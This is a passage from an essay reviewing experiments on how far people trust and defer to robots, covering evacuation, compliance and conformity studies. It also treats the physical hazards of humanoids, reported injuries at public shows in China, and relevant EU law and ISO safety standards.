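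While the volunteers completed a survey behind a closed door, artificial smoke filled the corridor and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit in red and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the door they had used to enter the building.

In the main comparison, all 26 volunteers followed the robot, although half of them had just watched it guide badly. Because that half was only 13 people, the true rate of following the robot after bad guiding could be as low as about 75 per cent, so the experiment rules out a collapse of trust but not a modest loss. The other 16 volunteers saw different kinds of failure. Robinette told R&D World that of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. When the robot made obvious errors during the emergency itself,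 some volunteers questioned it, but others still followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

Wagner, one of the researchers, thinks people believe that robots "know more about the world than they really do". He and his colleagues are more cautious in a later paper, *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (2018), where they hold that a decision involves trust only if the person knows of a safe alternative. Many volunteers had looked only at the robot and not noticed the exit sign. Others smelled the smoke but did not feel in danger, or treated it as part of the experiment. When the researchers asked volunteers whether following the robot meant they trusted it, 81 per cent said yes, but they may have inferred their trust from what they had just done.

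The researchers had expected people to abandon the faulty robot because that had happened in their online experiments, where people navigated an on-screen maze and could choose a robot guide. After the robot had guided them badly once, the share who chose it again fell by 50 per cent if the scenario was an emergency and by 30 per cent if only a one-dollar bonus was at stake. The experiment in a real building added smoke, noise, time pressure and a physical robot, so the robot's physical presence is only one possible reason for the difference.

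### A faulty household robot

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, studied the same question without an emergency. Forty people aged 19 to 60 came one at a time to a house at the University of Hertfordshire, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and a robot greeted them. The robot worked properly for some participants, but for the rest it carried out the wrong command and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

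The robot then made four odd requests, asking the participant to throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in to the friend's account with a password the robot supplied. People who had met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as willing as the others to do what it asked. Compliance depended more on whether the action could be undone. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment had only about a 50 per cent chance of detecting a fall in compliance from 70 to 40 per cent.

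In a companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), Salem and colleagues analysed how participants explained their choices. Twenty-six of the 40 described following instructions without questioning them, as if on autopilot. Eight mentioned being in an experiment, and six expressed regret. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researchers. One said people trust that someone has programmed a robot "to do the right thing". These answers suggest deference to the people behind the robot, as in the obedience experiments.

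### A robot at a locked door

*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) reports a field study at the locked entrances of two Harvard student residences, where signs warned residents not to let strangers in. The researchers placed a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, outside or inside the entrance. A hidden operator had it say, "Hello! Would you let me in?" or ask to be let out. In some sessions the robot carried a clear box of cookies with the logo of an invented delivery company, Robot Grub, and added that it was making a delivery. The study counted how many people helped the robot across 72 encounters with 108 people.

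| Who met the robot | Plain robot, entering | Cookie robot, entering | Plain robot, leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 3 of 16 | 16 of 21 | 4 of 10 |
| A group | 10 of 14 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 1 |

People on their own mostly ignored the plain robot and said afterwards that they did not know what it was for. When it carried a box of cookies, its purpose was obvious, and three quarters of people on their own let it in. The disguise changed the robot's appearance but not its wheels, motors or operator, and the size of the effect suggests that people respond strongly to signs of what a robot is for. Booth and colleagues report that several of Robinette's volunteers similarly said the lit-up words on the guide robot had made it seem legitimate.

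In 15 encounters, people mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. The researchers describe this only as a trend (p = 0.078). They also asked people who had helped about their concerns, but asked people who had refused for their reasons, which gave the helpers more of a prompt to mention a bomb.

Booth and colleagues count each time the robot got through the door as a case of overtrust. That seems too broad, since a student who opens a door to a cookie delivery may be making a sensible guess that happens to be unsafe. People also let human strangers in. Booth and colleagues cite a report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts, though that was in 1999. Because the experiment did not test a human stranger at the same door, it cannot show whether students deferred to the robot because it was a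 robot. The researchers also used only one robot, and they expect its looks to matter a great deal.

### Groups of robots

A person may also adopt a wrong answer because several robots agree on it. The psychologist Solomon Asch tested this effect in the 1950s with groups of people instead of robots. He asked participants which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People who almost never erred alone gave the group's wrong answer 37 per cent of the time.

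Several attempts to repeat this with robots, including one with four NAO robots, failed to produce the effect in adults. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, tested adults and children aged seven to nine with three NAOs. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Children Are Susceptible to Robot Peer Pressure, Study Suggests*, children answered correctly 87 per cent of the time when alone and 75 per cent with the robots. Adults resisted the robots, though people in the same role influenced them.

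Vollmer suggests in Bielefeld University's *Children Put on by Robots* (2018) that adults may have resisted the robots' wrong advice because the robots were small, since a 60-centimetre robot may seem more like an equal to a child than to an adult. The researchers had raised or lowered the robots' seats to match the participants, so eye level is unlikely to be the reason. But they did not test a larger robot, and adults differ from children in many ways besides height.

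Another experiment makes size a less likely explanation. In *Humans Conform to Robots*, Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018) used three snowman-shaped toy robots only 15 centimetres tall. Thirty people chose which of six pictures best matched a word such as "irony", a task with no obvious answer, and could then change their choice. Half of them saw the robots' choices before deciding whether to change. In six of the 20 rounds, all three robots chose the same picture, different from the participant's. People who saw the robots' choices switched to that picture in 29 per cent of these rounds, compared with 6 per cent for those who did not.

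Adults resisted NAO on an easy question but gave way to much smaller robots on an ambiguous one. The difficulty of the question therefore probably matters more than the robot's size, although the two experiments differed in other ways too. In the round where the answer seemed clearest to participants, nobody switched. Most people who explained why they had switched said that the robots seemed intelligent or that a majority is usually right, and none mentioned peer pressure. Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues later had 63 people play a similar game. They concluded in *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots* that robots can cause conformity both through peer pressure and by seeming to know the answer.

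In the picture game, the robots were right in three of the six rounds and the participant in the other three. Switching was as likely to help as to hurt, so the game does not show overtrust.

### Experiments that changed the body

*More Than Trust* (Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues, 2024) reports three pilot studies of first encounters with robots that address the question more directly. In one, 46 people watched videos of two robots giving the same instructions in a recorded human voice: TIAGo, which has a humanlike upper body, and a Turtlebot, a box on wheels. The robot told the viewer to follow it during a fire alarm, to hand over a driving licence or other identification, or to unplug the internet cable of a broken cleaning robot. The researchers then asked whether the viewer would comply, and why.

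| Instruction | Would comply with TIAGo | Would comply with Turtlebot |
|---|---|---|
| Follow me to the assembly point | 93% | 79% |
| Hand over your identification | 25% | 38% |
| Unplug the cable | 66% | 88% |

TIAGo, the larger and more humanlike robot, did better than the Turtlebot in the fire and worse in the other two situations. Viewers' explanations fit both the view that imposing robots gain authority and the view that friendly ones get more help. Some said TIAGo's broad shoulders made it look like a policeman or a guide, and doubted that the little Turtlebot could lead anyone out of a building. Others said they would have obeyed the Turtlebot because it was "cute" and unthreatening.

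The researchers report a significant effect of the robot's form, with a chi-squared statistic of 60.7, but the differences between the robots are too small to produce that figure. Each person saw two of the three situations, so there were at most about 31 answers per robot in each. With that many answers, differences of 14, 13 and 22 percentage points would together give a statistic of roughly 8. The threshold for significance is 7.8, so the effect of the body is borderline at best. The 60.7 probably reflects how much more willing people were to follow a robot out of a fire than to hand it their identification.

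These were also stated intentions, which depend on how researchers ask. In another pilot, 50 people read about the same situations without seeing a video, and 32 per cent said they would unplug the cable, less than half the rate for either robot on video. The two samples came from different places, which may account for some of the gap. Viewers also had no evidence that an instruction was wrong, so saying yes was not necessarily overtrust. Many who would follow the robot in the fire said they did not know where else to go.

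*Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots* (2012) compared two designs of guide robot in a simulated building. Each of 15 volunteers went through six scenarios, three with each design, and a third of the volunteers followed the robot every time. With so few volunteers, the experiment could detect only a very large difference between the designs.

Other experiments varied the body without giving bad advice. Cadets practised no longer when the much taller Baxter told them to keep working than when NAO did. Hinds's students consulted a humanlike robot about as often as a boxy one, but only when the robot knew more than they did. The experiments show that people will follow robots they have reason to doubt, but none shows that a larger or more humanlike body makes them do so more often. The closest evidence comes from people's stated intentions, where the effect of the body changed direction depending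 on the request.

### What extra following costs

An experiment on this would have to count how often people followed each robot's correct advice and its wrong advice separately, because a combined total would not show how often they followed wrong advice.

Suppose a robot disagrees with a person on 100 decisions, each with two options, and is right in 40 of them. The person follows a short robot 50 times and a tall one 70 times, regardless of whether the robot is right. With the short robot, the person is right in 20 of the 50 decisions where they follow it and 30 of the 50 where they keep their own answer, for a total of 50. With the tall robot, they are right in 28 of the 70 decisions where they follow it and 18 of the other 30, for a total of 46.

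| | Short robot | Tall robot |
|---|---|---|
| Times followed | 50 | 70 |
| Wrong advice followed | 30 | 42 |
| Right advice ignored | 20 | 12 |
| Person correct | 50 | 46 |

If f is the share of the robot's answers that the person follows, the number of correct decisions is

40f + 60(1 − f) = 60 − 20f

The person makes two fewer correct decisions for every ten extra times they follow the robot, and would be right 60 times if they never followed it. If the robot were right in 60 of the 100 disagreements, the tall robot would instead raise the person's score from 50 to 54. The effect of height can therefore be harmful or helpful, depending on how often the robot is right when the two disagree.

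A robot can be accurate overall and still be wrong more often than a person when the two disagree. Suppose they agree on 900 decisions and are right about all of them, but disagree on another 100, where the robot is right 40 times and the person 60 times. The robot is right 94 per cent of the time overall, but the person is right 96 per cent of the time and would make more mistakes by deferring to the robot when they disagree.

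### Robots that run on language models

When a language model supplies a robot's answers, the robot's body has almost no effect on how often they are wrong. The model usually has no information about the machine that will speak its answers. If a company runs the same model in a phone, a 1.3-metre humanoid and a 1.7-metre humanoid, the same questions will produce the same kinds of mistake in all three. A taller robot's camera may see over a counter, and a bigger robot may have room for a more powerful computer, but a person can't tell from height alone whether a robot has either advantage.

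This differs from judging a machine's physical work. Gervasi's participants could see that a large robot arm moved steadily, which was relevant to how well it would hold a part. A humanoid's build has no such relevance to whether its advice about a medicine's dose is correct. Fluent speech may mislead people too. Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers (2021) found that people conformed more often to an assistant with a human voice than to one that used text.

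Recent experiments with such robots mostly haven't tested whether people follow wrong advice. In 2025, Kushina and colleagues had Ameca, a humanoid taller than most men, speak lines from a language model. The robot chatted about hobbies and films, and the 19 participants rated their comfort, so it gave them no bad advice to follow. In the 2026 experiment on communication effort, software agents ran the robot and reported faults to an experimenter, who could take over. This protects participants but also removes some of the mistakes needed to test overtrust.

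Language models also make it harder to compare bodies, because their answers can change from one session to the next. If a model is wrong 10 per cent of the time and each participant hears 20 answers, about one participant in eight will hear no mistakes, and about as many will hear four or more. Researchers could solve this by recording one set of answers, mistakes included, and using it with every body, but the conversation would then lose some of the flexibility that makes these robots different from scripted ones.

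People may follow an artificial system's choice even when it makes no sense to them. *Contextualized Affective Interactions With Robots* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments by Klichowski in which people had to decide urgently without knowing which action was right. More than 85 per cent of those who saw what an AI did copied its senseless action. A more impressive body could have raised that share only a little.

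### Stated confidence

Researchers have proposed that robots should show people how much to rely on them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes Robinette and colleagues' conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or make clear when they are malfunctioning.

A robot that says how sure it is can help people decide when to follow its advice. In the example above, suppose the robot says it is sure in 50 of the 100 disagreements and is right in 32 of those, and says it is unsure in the other 50 and is right in only 8. A person who follows it only when it is sure will be right 74 times, compared with 60 for someone who always ignores it. This works only if the robot's stated confidence tracks its real accuracy. If it sounds equally sure of everything, people can't use its confidence to tell which advice to follow.

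The experimental evidence is weaker. In the staged fire, some volunteers followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. In one of Weerawardhana's pilots, 50 people rated how persuasive a robot's assurances would be. For a fire, 12 gave the top rating to a repetition of the instruction and 8 to a statistic about how well meeting at the assembly point works, perhaps because people in a hurry may not want a probability. For handing over identification, where they had time to think, background information did best.

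Explanations can also increase deference. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020), Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues simulated an emergency in which a guide robot sent people one way while a computer-animated crowd went another. People were more likely to follow the robot when it explained itself. A fluent explanation would presumably also make people more likely to follow a robot that was sending them the wrong way.

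### Visible errors

Seeing a robot make mistakes can reduce overtrust, but whether it does seems to depend on what the mistakes are and when people see them. In the picture game, people who had switched to the robots' answer and found it right switched again in the next such round 55 per cent of the time. People who had found it wrong switched again 29 per cent of the time, and more than half of them never followed the robots again. Pepper's errors in the Drexel experiment also reduced reliance. But in the experiments in Salem's house and Robinette's building, people noticed the robot's faults and complied anyway.

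In the picture game, people saw the robots fail at the same task they were about to rely on them for, and had time to think about it. Finding the way to a meeting is similar to leading an evacuation, but the volunteers may not have connected the robot's earlier wrong turn with the evacuation once the alarm went off. A robot that drives badly may still seem to know what its owner wants done with the letters.

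*A matter of consequences* reports a study of 154 people who worked through an interactive storyboard and another of six people who met a physical robot repeatedly over three weeks. Errors damaged trust most when they came early and had severe consequences. A reliable robot makes few errors, so people have little reason to stay alert. Jeon and colleagues describe a video simulation by Ullrich and colleagues in which a robot fed a pet reliably. People's trust rose quickly and they checked on the robot less and less, which is reasonable only while it keeps working. Designers could plant harmless mistakes to keep people alert, but the resulting loss of trust would also make people ignore good advice, which in the example above does as much harm as following bad advice.

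### Matching appearance to ability

Another proposal is to make a robot look no more capable than it is. *Overtrusting robots*, a research agenda, argues that people trust a humanlike robot differently from a robotic arm in a car factory. Hinds and colleagues recommend making unreliable robots look like machines, but they base this on how responsible students felt, not on how much the students relied on the robot.

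Weerawardhana and colleagues advise designers to give a robot a professional look that conveys its competence. Their participants' comments support this as a way to get people to comply, but people would also comply with a robot that looks professional and is bad at its job. The advice is safe only if someone first checks that the robot is competent.

The best evidence that a robot's appearance can mislead people concerns labels and props. People who were alone were four times as likely to let a robot into a residence when it carried a box of cookies, and a lit-up title helped persuade people to follow the robot in the staged fire. Owners could therefore avoid giving a robot a title, uniform or logo that implies abilities or permissions it lacks. The case for also limiting its height is much weaker, because researchers have not shown that height makes people trust a robot too much.

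### Whether the EU's ban on manipulation covers a robot's body

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques that distort people's behaviour, whether or not the distortion is intended. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

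The article does not mention bodies, and a fixed height is hard to fit into it. People can see how tall a robot is, so its height is not subliminal in the ordinary sense, even if they do not notice that it influences them. A manufacturer may also choose a height so that the robot can reach a shelf. Movement controlled by software is more likely to fall under the article. For example, a sales robot's software might learn that hesitant customers sign for a loan more often when the robot raises its torso and leans over them. Leaning over them would then be a technique the system uses, and a loan that ruins someone is a significant harm.

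Most of the effects in these experiments would fall well short of the threshold. Faber's short table led people to answer about 50 more questions, which wastes their time but does little damage. A guide robot that sent people towards a blocked room in a real fire would cause grave harm, but if the cause was a faulty sensor, nobody would have manipulated anyone on purpose. Product-safety and liability law seems better suited to that case. The Turtlebot at the residence door carried an invented company's logo, which deceived people, but a hidden person was driving it, so it may not have counted as an AI system.

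The same article gives children some extra protection by banning AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, again if significant harm is likely. Vollmer's finding that robots swayed children but not adults suggests the ban could apply, for instance, to a toy robot that presses children to do something dangerous. A regulator would still have to show that the system exploited the child's age. A small, friendly body would be only part of that evidence, alongside what the robot said and what its maker knew.

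## When fear of a large robot is justified

Fear of a robot is unwarranted only if it exceeds the danger, so the danger has to be estimated first. Any robot that walks on two legs can fall, and its size largely determines how much harm a fall could do. A falling robot releases energy equal to its mass, times the strength of gravity (9.81), times the distance its centre of mass drops. If the centre of mass is halfway up the body and the robot ends up flat on the floor, the energy in joules is

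mass × 9.81 × height ÷ 2

The table applies this to two made-up robots, two available to buyers in 2026, and the average humanoid of 2025. The average comes from *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE.

| Robot | Height | Mass | Energy released in a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small example | 1.3 m | 35 kg | about 220 J |
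| Large example | 1.7 m | 70 kg | about 580 J |
| Unitree G1 | 1.32 m | 35 kg | about 230 J |
| 1X NEO | 1.68 m | 29.9 kg | about 250 J |
| Average humanoid, 2025 | 1.63 m | 66 kg | about 530 J |

The smaller example robot lands with as much energy as a 23-kilogram sack dropped from one metre, and the larger one with as much as a 60-kilogram sack dropped from the same height. These are rough upper estimates, because a robot's joints absorb some of the energy and a person underneath would take only part of the rest.

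Most of the difference comes from mass. Doubling the mass doubles the energy, while the extra 40 centimetres of height add only 31 per cent. NEO is taller than the G1 but lighter, so its fall releases only about 20 joules more. Someone much more afraid of NEO than of the G1 because of its height would be overestimating the danger of its fall. Raising the screen of the 14-kilogram Giraff from its lowest to its highest position adds at most 26 joules, and less if most of the weight is in the base.

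Height matters more for how far a fall reaches. A robot that topples like a pole can hit anyone standing closer to it than its height. In the approach experiment with the Booster T1, people let the robot come closer than that when its arms were down, so it could have hit them if it had fallen forwards. A distance that feels comfortable can therefore be too short to be safe, and people have reason to stand further back from a taller walking robot.

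### Speed, grip and balance

A robot that bumps into someone while walking does much less damage than one that falls on them. The energy of a moving body is half its mass times its speed squared, so a 70-kilogram robot walking at 1 metre a second carries 35 joules, about a sixteenth of what it releases in a fall. At 2 metres a second it carries 140 joules. Doubling the speed adds as much energy as quadrupling the mass, so people have good reason to be wary of a fast robot even if it is small.

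A robot's limb can also move much faster than the rest of its body. If a lower leg has an effective mass of 2 kilograms and swings at 6 metres a second, it carries 36 joules of kinetic energy, about twice as much as a whole 35-kilogram robot walking at 1 metre a second. A kick delivers that energy through the small area of the foot.

A slow robot hand carries little energy, but it can still grip or squeeze hard because its motors can keep pushing. The G1's joints can produce more than 100 newton metres of torque, according to a Futurism article quoted in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026). At 30 centimetres from the joint, that is a force of about 330 newtons, or the weight of a 34-kilogram object. A person cannot judge this force from a robot's height, because a short robot may have stronger motors than a tall one.

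A walking robot that has to balance actively may also fall if someone cuts its power, whereas most wheeled robots stop, so an emergency stop can itself cause an accident. Prather and Keller warn that a machine of more than 60 kilograms could trap a pet, a toddler or an old person underneath. They add that nearly all current humanoids have hard coverings of metal, carbon fibre or plastic.

### Reported injuries

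Humanoids have hurt several people at public venues in China since late 2025. The reported injuries came from kicks and a collision, not from falls. In November 2025 a robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face on a nursery school visit to a science museum in Xiangyang, according to RTP's *Menina de cinco anos perde quatro dentes após ser atingida por robô* (2026). She lost four teeth and needed stitches in her lip. The museum said the robot's operator had misjudged the safe distance.

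The girl's mother, who had watched the security footage, told the *Yangtse Evening Post* (2026) that the robot took two steps forward, raised its leg and spun while her daughter stood still. She said there was no barrier or warning line. The museum said this was a rehearsal, not a scheduled show. The *Yangcheng Evening News* (2026) reported that the company running the shows settled with the family in August 2026. The museum was still putting on robot performances that month.

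China Newsweek (2026), a Chinese magazine, identified the robot as a Unitree and described two more accidents. In Chengdu in February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path during a show, moved into the crowd and knocked down an elderly spectator, who was bruised. In Urumqi in June, a humanoid performing martial arts hit a boy in the stomach with a spinning kick. Neither venue had put up a barrier. Prada identifies the Urumqi robot as a G1 in a clown wig and reports that the boy was not seriously hurt.

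The G1 is short, so keeping back only from tall robots would not have protected the boy. But three accidents cannot show whether small humanoids hurt people more often than large ones, because nobody has counted the hours each kind spends near the public. Journalists are also more likely to report a child being kicked than a minor injury such as a bruised shin. The number of shows is also growing fast. China Newsweek cites an estimate that the country's robot rental market would grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026.

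The reports show that the danger to spectators depended on what the robot was doing and how close they stood. An amusement park manager told China Newsweek that his staff ban large, fast movements when robots are interacting with children, and clear people away before any big movement. He said these precautions were voluntary and that there was no common standard for how far children should be from a robot.

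A robot can also frighten people without hurting them. In November 2026 a hospital in Nanjing removed a guide robot with long black hair after its very humanlike appearance and strange posture startled visitors, according to the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times* (2026). One visitor wrote online that she had almost fainted.

### What the safety rules cover

ISO 13482 is the main international standard for robots that serve people. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots on the ground, but excludes industrial and medical robots, toys, and anything that travels faster than 20 kilometres an hour (International Organization for Standardization, 2014). That limit is about four times walking pace, so it excludes hardly any humanoids.

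A new edition will cover service robots in homes and businesses. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a final draft awaiting approval. Its summary mentions physical contact between people and robots but not a robot's height, its distance from people or its appearance. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, objects that the revision covers identifying hazards and assessing risks but sets no limits and proposes no test methods for robots that collaborate with people. Without a limit, two manufacturers could assess the same risk and settle on different safe distances.

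ISO is also writing ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that must balance actively. According to BSI, the British standards body, it is meant to fill a gap because the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover factories. Novanta, a supplier in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline.

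The scope of the committee draft, which ISO has published, covers only workplaces that keep the public out and excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. Either exclusion would probably have put the Xiangyang robot outside the standard, because it was in a museum and someone was operating it. The scope covers all significant hazards of balancing robots, which would include falling, but does not mention height, distance or appearance.

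Prather and Keller's report recommends what future standards should contain, but it is not binding. It treats stability as the biggest obstacle to using humanoids widely, and proposes that ASTM, another standards body, develop test methods while IEEE works on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds. It also calls for guidance on perceived safety and warns that a lifelike form leads people to expect more intelligence and emotional understanding than a robot has. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety and that standards lagged behind the technology.

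Annex III of the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which is due to apply from January 2027, requires manufacturers to prevent both dangerous contact with moving parts and the psychological stress that interacting with a machine may cause. They must adapt these precautions to whether people only share a space with the machine or work directly with it. A separate clause on ergonomics requires them to minimise psychological stress on operators. Where relevant, they must also design the machine to communicate its planned actions to operators in an understandable way.

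These clauses do not require the stress to be reasonable, so a robot that could not hurt anyone might still fail to meet them if it frightened the people working beside it. They also set no maximum height or minimum distance. A manufacturer could try to meet them with a lower body, a slower approach or a clear warning before each movement. The Serbian standards body, ISS, lists the regulation among the related laws in its entry for the revised service robot standard, *naSRPS EN ISO 13482:2025*.

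### One robot in two postures

A manufacturer that wants to reduce stress might start with posture, which can change a robot's outline without new parts. Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safe Spot*, using Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot, fitted with an arm. In the dominant version, Spot trotted on straight legs with its arm raised. In the submissive version, it crawled on bent legs with its arm pulled in. Both versions had a top speed of 0.5 metres a second and kept the same half-metre margin around obstacles.

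Twenty-one people each met the robot 32 times, 16 times in each version, in random order. In one set-up, they walked towards it along a corridor 1.2 metres wide. In the other, their path crossed the robot's. Motion trackers recorded the positions of the person and the robot ten times a second.

Afterwards, people rated the submissive version 3.5 for safety on a five-point scale and the dominant one 3.2. Eleven of the 21 described the dominant version more negatively, calling it intimidating, scary or rude. One said it felt intimidating because it reached eye level. But people walked around both versions in much the same way, with no significant difference in how close they came, how long they took to get past, or whether they or the robot reached the crossing point first. People got there before the robot in 81.5 per cent of the crossing trials.

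The set-up may partly explain why people walked no differently around the two versions. The researchers chose a corridor 1.2 metres wide to force people close to the robot, which left little room to avoid it, and they told everyone not to collide with it. A timid person in an open lobby could have taken a wider path. The ratings have a different weakness, because each person had seen both versions many times before filling in the form and could easily have guessed what the researchers were comparing.

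The experiment is better controlled than one that compares two models, but it changed how the robot moved as well as how it looked, since trotting and crawling are different gaits. One participant thought the lower robot was slower and assumed it would detect people in time, although nothing suggests that its sensors worked better when it crouched. Another had a practical worry about the taller stance, that they might touch the robot while swinging their arms. The crouch also unsettled one participant, who compared it to an animal stalking its prey and felt that the robot might pounce.

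### Whether fear fades

If fear of a robot is mostly a reaction to something unfamiliar, it should fade as people get used to it. Comfort distances shrank with experience in Obaid's and Leichtmann's experiments, which is some evidence for this. But in Hashimoto's study, the 11 people who had already met Spot in person rated it less safe (3.3) than the 10 who knew it only from photos and videos (3.5). People were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways. One participant felt less comfortable near the robot after it seemed to stumble, which is a sensible response to new information.

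*Integrating Perceptions* (Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi, 2025) tested repeated exposure to a wheeled robot that evacuated casualties in a simulated rescue. The robot carried 31 of the 61 participants, who played casualties, while the other 30 watched as bystanders. Each participant went through six trials, two in each of three driving modes. The paper concludes that repeated exposure made the casualties feel less safe, but their safety ratings rose from 3.58 to 4.11 on a five-point scale between the first and second trials. The bystanders' ratings stayed at about 4.3.

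The conclusion rests on an index that the researchers calculated from the robot's distance and speed:

index = ((distance − stopping distance − 0.46) ÷ (3.7 − 0.46))^ρ

Distances are in metres, and the index is limited to a range from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). The limits of 0.46 and 3.7 metres correspond to Hall's intimate and social zones. The exponent ρ is fitted to each person's ratings, and a low value means the person tolerates closeness. For a stationary robot 2 metres away, the index is 0.48 if ρ is 1 but 0.81 if ρ is 0.29, the average for the casualties.

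The casualties' average index fell from 0.88 to 0.83. But the researchers describe fitting a single ρ to each person. If they did, the index could change between trials only if the robot's distance or speed changed, so the drop would not measure any change in people's feelings. The ratings are better evidence, and they suggest that people who rode on the robot got used to it. They do not show whether this would last, since all six trials took place one after another.

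People's fear of a large robot can fade while the robot remains dangerous. They get used to it by seeing nothing go wrong, and if accidents are rare, they can work near it for a long time without seeing one. Suppose a humanoid falls at random, on average once in every 1,000 hours, and a nurse works near it for 400 hours a year. The chance that she sees no fall in the first year is e^(−0.4), or about 67 per cent. She might then believe that the robot does not fall, although a fall could still injure her.

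Habituation is more useful when it removes a fear that exceeded the hazard from the start, as it might with a tall, light telepresence robot. Testing this would take months of observation in a real workplace, recording people's ratings, their distance from the robot and the robot's faults.

### Looking safer than it is

People can also make the opposite error and fear a small or friendly-looking robot too little. The G1 in Urumqi wore a clown wig while performing kicks, and China Newsweek reports that a wedding company hired a small robot as a flower child. Two months before the Xiangyang accident, the museum released a video inviting the public to "dance with the robots", according to the *Yangtse Evening Post*. This doesn't prove that the spectators stood closer because the robots seemed harmless, since people also crowd round dangerous-looking machines if nobody stops them. But a costume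 or an invitation doesn't warn people that a robot is about to kick.

A soft covering makes a robot's blows less dangerous because it spreads the force over a larger area and gives the moving part more distance to stop in. If an arm carrying 4 joules stops within 2 millimetres, the average force is 2,000 newtons. If padding lets it stop over 2 centimetres, the average force is 200 newtons. But the same padding cannot safely stop a whole falling robot. A falling NEO carries roughly 250 joules, and stopping it within 2 centimetres would take an average force of more than 12,000 newtons. People are right to worry less about a bump from a soft robot, but one that falls on a child is still dangerous.

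Designers disagree about how much reassurance a robot's body should give. Hashimoto and colleagues argue that people need to feel safe around robots before they will accept them in places such as hospital corridors, and they see posture as a way to reassure people. Arntz and colleagues had a similar aim for industrial robots. Unjustified fear can cause harm, because a nurse who avoids a delivery robot may carry heavy supplies herself, and someone startled by a robot on a staircase may fall.

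Critics want a robot's appearance to match what it can do. Hinds's case for machine-like robots, Lacey and Caudwell's objection to cute ones, and Prather and Keller's warning about lifelike ones all fit this view. These arguments mostly concern a robot's competence or its access to information, but they also apply to physical force. A childlike face on a 70-kilogram machine gives people no reason to keep clear of it when it loses its balance.

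Hashimoto and colleagues note that Boston Dynamics presents its robots as intended "to help, not to harm" and forbids customers to arm them. But the art collective MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on Spot, one of the company's robots, and let people control it over the internet to show how easily someone could misuse it. Making Spot crouch would not have changed what it could do with the gun.

Much of the dispute is about whether a reassuring look changes what people do. If it only improves ratings, as in Hashimoto's corridor study, designers can make people more comfortable without bringing them closer to danger. If it also leads them to come closer, turn their backs or let children play beside the robot, it adds risk. Nobody has tested this with a robot that could fall or kick, and the existing experiments mostly involved adults who knew researchers were watching.

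Joosse's experiment suggests that sound would be a more useful warning than a menacing appearance, because people could hear from the engine noise that the robot was slowing down. A robot that always looks threatening frightens people even when it is standing safely on a charger, and its appearance doesn't help them tell when it is about to move. A humanoid could keep a friendly face and still sound a warning before a fast movement. Its operator could also mark the floor as far out as the robot could fall or kick, which for a 1.7-metre robot would be at least 1.7 metres, however harmless it looked.
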